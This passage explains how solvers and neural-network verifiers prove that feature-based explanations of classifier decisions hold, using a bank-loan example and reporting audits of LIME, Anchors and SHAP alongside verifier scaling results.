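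A determining set has to work for every input, so the analyst lets the inputs vary rather than fixing them to one applicant's values. The analyst gives the solver two copies of the model, with inputs x and z, and requires x and z to agree on the features in S but produce different outputs. Any solution is a violating pair. If there is no solution, S is a determining set.

For U, the solver might return 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, because both applicants are urban and the model refuses only the second. For {D, I}, both copies have the same values of D and I, so they always make the same decision and the solver finds no such pair.

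*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes this technique, called self-composition, which comes from software security. Security engineers use it to check whether secret data can leak into a program's public output. They search for two runs that differ only in the secret but produce different public outputs.

If every combination of feature values is possible, the analyst can test the features separately. Bassan and colleagues prove that S is then a determining set exactly when each feature outside S is redundant, meaning that changing it alone never changes the output. If two inputs x and z agree on S, we can turn x into z by changing the features outside S one at a time. If none of these changes affects the output, x and z must have the same output.

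This shortcut fails when some inputs are impossible. In the bank whose urban branches handle exactly the applicants with D = 1 and I = 0, the refused applicant is (1, 0, 1), and the three accepted ones are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The refused applicant differs from each of the others in at least two features. Every feature therefore looks redundant when tested separately, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the empty set determines the decision. The test with two copies still works if the solver also receives the rules for which inputs can occur.

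Two copies double the size of the problem. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that the tools available in 2017 could not check one global property of this kind, robustness to small changes around every input. Newer tools can check it for some networks. The paper suggests that trained networks may be simpler in practice than their size allows.

### Why some proofs are expensive

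Cooper and Amgoud cite a proof that checking whether an explanation is locally sufficient is co-NP-complete for classifiers in general. A false explanation has a counterexample that anyone can confirm by running the model. But nobody knows of a type of short, easily checked proof that exists for every true explanation, or of a checking method that is fast for every model. The number of solver calls needed to find a minimal explanation grows only moderately with the number of features, but each call may be slow.

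Decision trees are easy to check. The program goes through the leaves whose output differs from the one being explained and checks whether the path to each leaf contradicts the explanation. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The bank's model, drawn as a tree, has only one leaf for refusals, and its path requires D = 1, so an explanation with D = 0 rules out every refusal. For a determining set, the program can compare pairs of leaves in the same way.

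Adding many trees together makes the problem hard again. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have 8⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) combinations of leaves, and a solver has to find out which can occur and what each one adds up to.

Explanations of single decisions are easy to prove for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. A program fixes the features in the explanation, gives every other feature its least favourable value, and checks whether the decision changes. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) describes a tool that proves explanations for such models much faster than heuristic tools estimate them. In the paper's tests, the heuristic tools Anchors and SHAP took 1.55 and 99.58 seconds per explanation, respectively.

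Bassan and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of features determines the output is hard even for perceptrons. Suppose four yes-or-no features have weights 3, 5, 9 and 1, and the output is 1 if the total is at least 11. The last feature matters only if the other three can add up to exactly 10. They can't, so those three determine the output. With a threshold of 13, they would have to add up to 12, and 3 + 9 does, so the last feature matters. With 100 large weights, no known method can always quickly find out whether some of them add up to a given total.

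### Audits of LIME, Anchors and SHAP

Solvers allow researchers to check how often popular tools give explanations that hold for every input. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class and up to three questions on each path. They then had Anchors and LIME explain every distinct input. Because LIME scores features without saying how many to keep, they gave it the size of a minimal explanation as its target. For each explanation, a solver searched all possible inputs for a counterexample:

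| Dataset | Distinct inputs | Anchors explanations that failed | LIME explanations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of adults (census) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Bad loans on Lending Club | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

The difference between the datasets makes sense given how many features a correct explanation needs. On the Lending Club data, correct minimal explanations averaged 1.4 features and those from Anchors averaged 1.3. On the German credit data, the averages were 9.0 and only 2.2. These failures were quick to find, since checking an explanation took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average.

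In this audit, one exception anywhere in the input space counts as a failure, while Anchors aims only for a precision of 95%. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured the precision of Anchors' rules in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They used a model counter, which estimates how many solutions a set of conditions has, to count the inputs that satisfy a rule and then those among them that get the same output. Dividing the second count by the first gives the precision.

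Their models were binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1, which makes them easier to write as logical formulas. Even with about 25 neurons per layer, one network needed 290,000 logical clauses. For 300 inputs from each of three datasets, Anchors estimated an average precision of about 0.99. The precision calculated by counting differed from these estimates by an average of 0.13 for the Lending Club data, 0.25 for the North Carolina data and 0.34 for the census data.

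Those gaps may arise because Anchors and the counter measure precision over different populations, rather than because Anchors estimated badly. Anchors redraws values from real rows, while the counter gives equal weight to every combination of values, however unlikely. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps fell to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20. Someone who reads "99% precise" cannot know which of these populations was used.

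*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) later addressed part of this problem with an audit that excludes inputs that break rules extracted from the data, which removes some impossible counterexamples. Under this audit, SHAP, treated as a way of selecting features, did best. Usually more than 80% of its explanations were correct, compared with more than 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. The vast majority of the correct explanations still contained superfluous features.

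Heuristic tools did worse on images. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks on 100 images from each of three standard datasets. Explanations from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of the small photos in CIFAR-10. For SIS, another sampling method, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. The tests allowed only limited changes to each pixel, so the explanations that failed did so even on images close to the original.

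### Proofs for continuous inputs

Exact incomes were a problem in a sample because they rarely repeat, but a solver doesn't need repeats. To test whether income alone determines the bank's decision, the analyst gives both copies of the model the same unknown income. The model only compares income with £40,000, so the solver has just two cases to check, however many incomes are possible. It finds a violating pair below £40,000, in which only one applicant has a past default.

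Tree models always allow this, because each tree compares features with a finite list of cutoffs. A neural network has no such list, but a program called a verifier can still check whole ranges of inputs. A simple method is to calculate the highest and lowest value each neuron could have. In an example from *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a small network has three inputs between 0 and 1, and the explanation fixes the last two at 1. A neuron that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ must then be between 3 and 5. Repeating this through the rest of the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for the first class and between 46 and 55 for the second. The network therefore predicts the second class for every value of x₁ between 0 and 1.

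Overlapping ranges would not have refuted the explanation, because calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. If x is between 0 and 1, calculating with ranges puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Verifiers reduce this error by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Each case fixes whether a particular ReLU's input is negative or positive, which makes that neuron's formula linear. Checking every combination of cases gives an exact answer, but a network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ combinations.

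Merging neurons that behave alike also saves time. The smaller network outputs ranges that are guaranteed to include the original network's scores, so an explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the program looks for a real counterexample and, if it finds none, merges fewer neurons and tries again. In tests on images, merging reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for photos and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

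*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) removes many pixels from an explanation at once. It calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the winning class's guaranteed lead, the whole group can vary together without changing the class. Checking each pixel separately would not be enough, because two pixels that can each vary alone may change the class when they vary together.

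On one traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations averaged 322 pixels and took 7 seconds, compared with 338 pixels and 185 seconds for the leading earlier tool, VeriX+. On another traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger, at 333 pixels against 313, although the paper says they are consistently smaller. They can also contain unnecessary pixels because the limits are not exact. On a digit network, a second pass with an exact solver reduced the average from 122 pixels to 114 and raised the total time from 6 seconds to 34.

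All these explanations fix exact values, so one that includes a feature like income can be proven and still cover hardly anyone else, as with "a past default and an income of £18,250" as the reason for a refusal. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) describes explanations made of inequalities, such as x₁ ≥ 3 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. For the bank, one such explanation would be "a past default and an income below £40,000", which covers everyone the model refuses. One of the paper's methods slows down more than VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, as networks get deeper.

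Verifiers can also check claims about a network's internal parts, such as circuits, which are parts that researchers believe are responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually find circuits by heuristic methods, and even small changes to an input can make a circuit stop matching the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces methods for finding circuits with guarantees that hold throughout a continuous region of inputs.

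### How large a network a verifier can handle

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a faster algorithm on four networks. The number of ReLUs largely determines how hard a network is to verify. These are the average times for one handwritten digit:

| ReLUs | Parameters | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31,000 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 157,000 | 48 seconds |
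| about 25,000 | 218,000 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 17 million | 74 minutes |

The two larger networks were trained to be robust and easier to verify, so ordinary networks of that size would probably be harder. Current language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the table.

The times for the larger networks also include many checks that the verifier stopped after 60 seconds without finishing. Under the usual definition, a pixel stays in the explanation if its check times out, even though it may be irrelevant. On the largest network, computing such an explanation for a CIFAR-10 photo took over seven hours, and the verifier found no counterexample for any pixel it kept.

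De Palma and colleagues sort pixels into three groups: those that can safely vary, those for which the verifier found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. They let the undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For digits on the largest network, an average of 207 of the 784 pixels had a counterexample and 249 were undecided, though these averages come from only three images.

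Fixing both groups still guarantees the class. But a counterexample may also depend on changes to undecided pixels, so it doesn't prove that the explanation must include the pixel in question. In a small example from the same paper, a feature that could safely vary under the usual procedure had a counterexample under the new one. It is also hard to learn much from an explanation that fixes more than half of an image.

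### The region behind the proof

Most proofs for neural networks cover only a region around one input, and the size of that region can change the explanation. Suppose an applicant has a past default and earns £18,250. If incomes can vary by up to £5,000, every income in the region is low, so the past default alone guarantees a refusal. If incomes can vary by up to £25,000, the region includes people who earn more than £40,000, so the explanation has to include income. Both proofs are correct, but someone who reads only the first could think that the model ignores income.

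The explanation can be empty if the region is so small that no permitted change affects the output. This means that the model is stable near that input, not that it doesn't use its features. A report of a proven explanation therefore has to include the region, just as a report of a precision has to include the population.

### The formula and the running software

A proof applies only to the formula given to the solver. The solver for boosted trees calculates with exact fractions, while the software that runs the model normally rounds its numbers. If two classes have nearly equal scores, rounding could change which one the model predicts. The bank's software may also fill in a missing income or convert a currency before the model receives the application, and a proof about the model alone doesn't cover mistakes in those steps.

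Some researchers explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to it and proving things about the simpler one. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that such guarantees need not hold for the original. Similarly, if the bank retrains its model every month, last month's proof may not hold for today's decisions. An outside auditor also needs evidence that the formula the bank provided describes the model it runs.

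### When the class is certain but the confidence is not

Even a correct proof about the running model covers only the output that the analyst chose. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) examines how far a model's confidence can fall while an explanation that guarantees the class still applies. In one case from the census data, a model assigned a class with 98% confidence. Five features were enough to guarantee that class, but the confidence was only 51% for some other inputs with the same five values.

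The solver calculates this minimum by finding, among the inputs that satisfy the explanation, the one with the lowest confidence in the class. This optimisation replaces the search for a counterexample. The deletion algorithm then removes a feature only if the minimum stays above a level the user chooses. For the person in the census data, a different set of six features guaranteed a confidence of 89%.

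They repeated this with boosted trees on four datasets, explaining 100 inputs from each of two classes. The averages for one class were as follows, where the stricter explanations had to preserve at least 75% of the original score, measured before the model converts it to a probability:

| Dataset | Confidence for the explained input | Minimum, ordinary explanation | Features used | Minimum, stricter explanation | Features used |
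|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 84% | 59% | 3.5 of 10 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Adult (census) | 87% | 58% | 4.9 of 14 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 99% | 62% | 3.3 of 22 | 99% | 8.0 |
| Spambase | 92% | 52% | 13.3 of 57 | 89% | 19.1 |

The ordinary explanations often allow inputs on which the model is almost undecided. Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest because they measure it against the total number of features. That description is fair for Spambase, but the mushroom explanations more than doubled in length.

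The minimum is also taken over every combination of values, including combinations that may never occur, so the model's confidence on real inputs may rarely fall close to it. A high minimum doesn't mean that the model is right, because the solver proves only how confident the model will be, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

A stronger guarantee doesn't always need a longer explanation. For 1% to 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and class, the program found another explanation of the same length with a higher minimum confidence. Two proven explanations can therefore be the same length, yet one may cover inputs on which the model is close to changing its decision.
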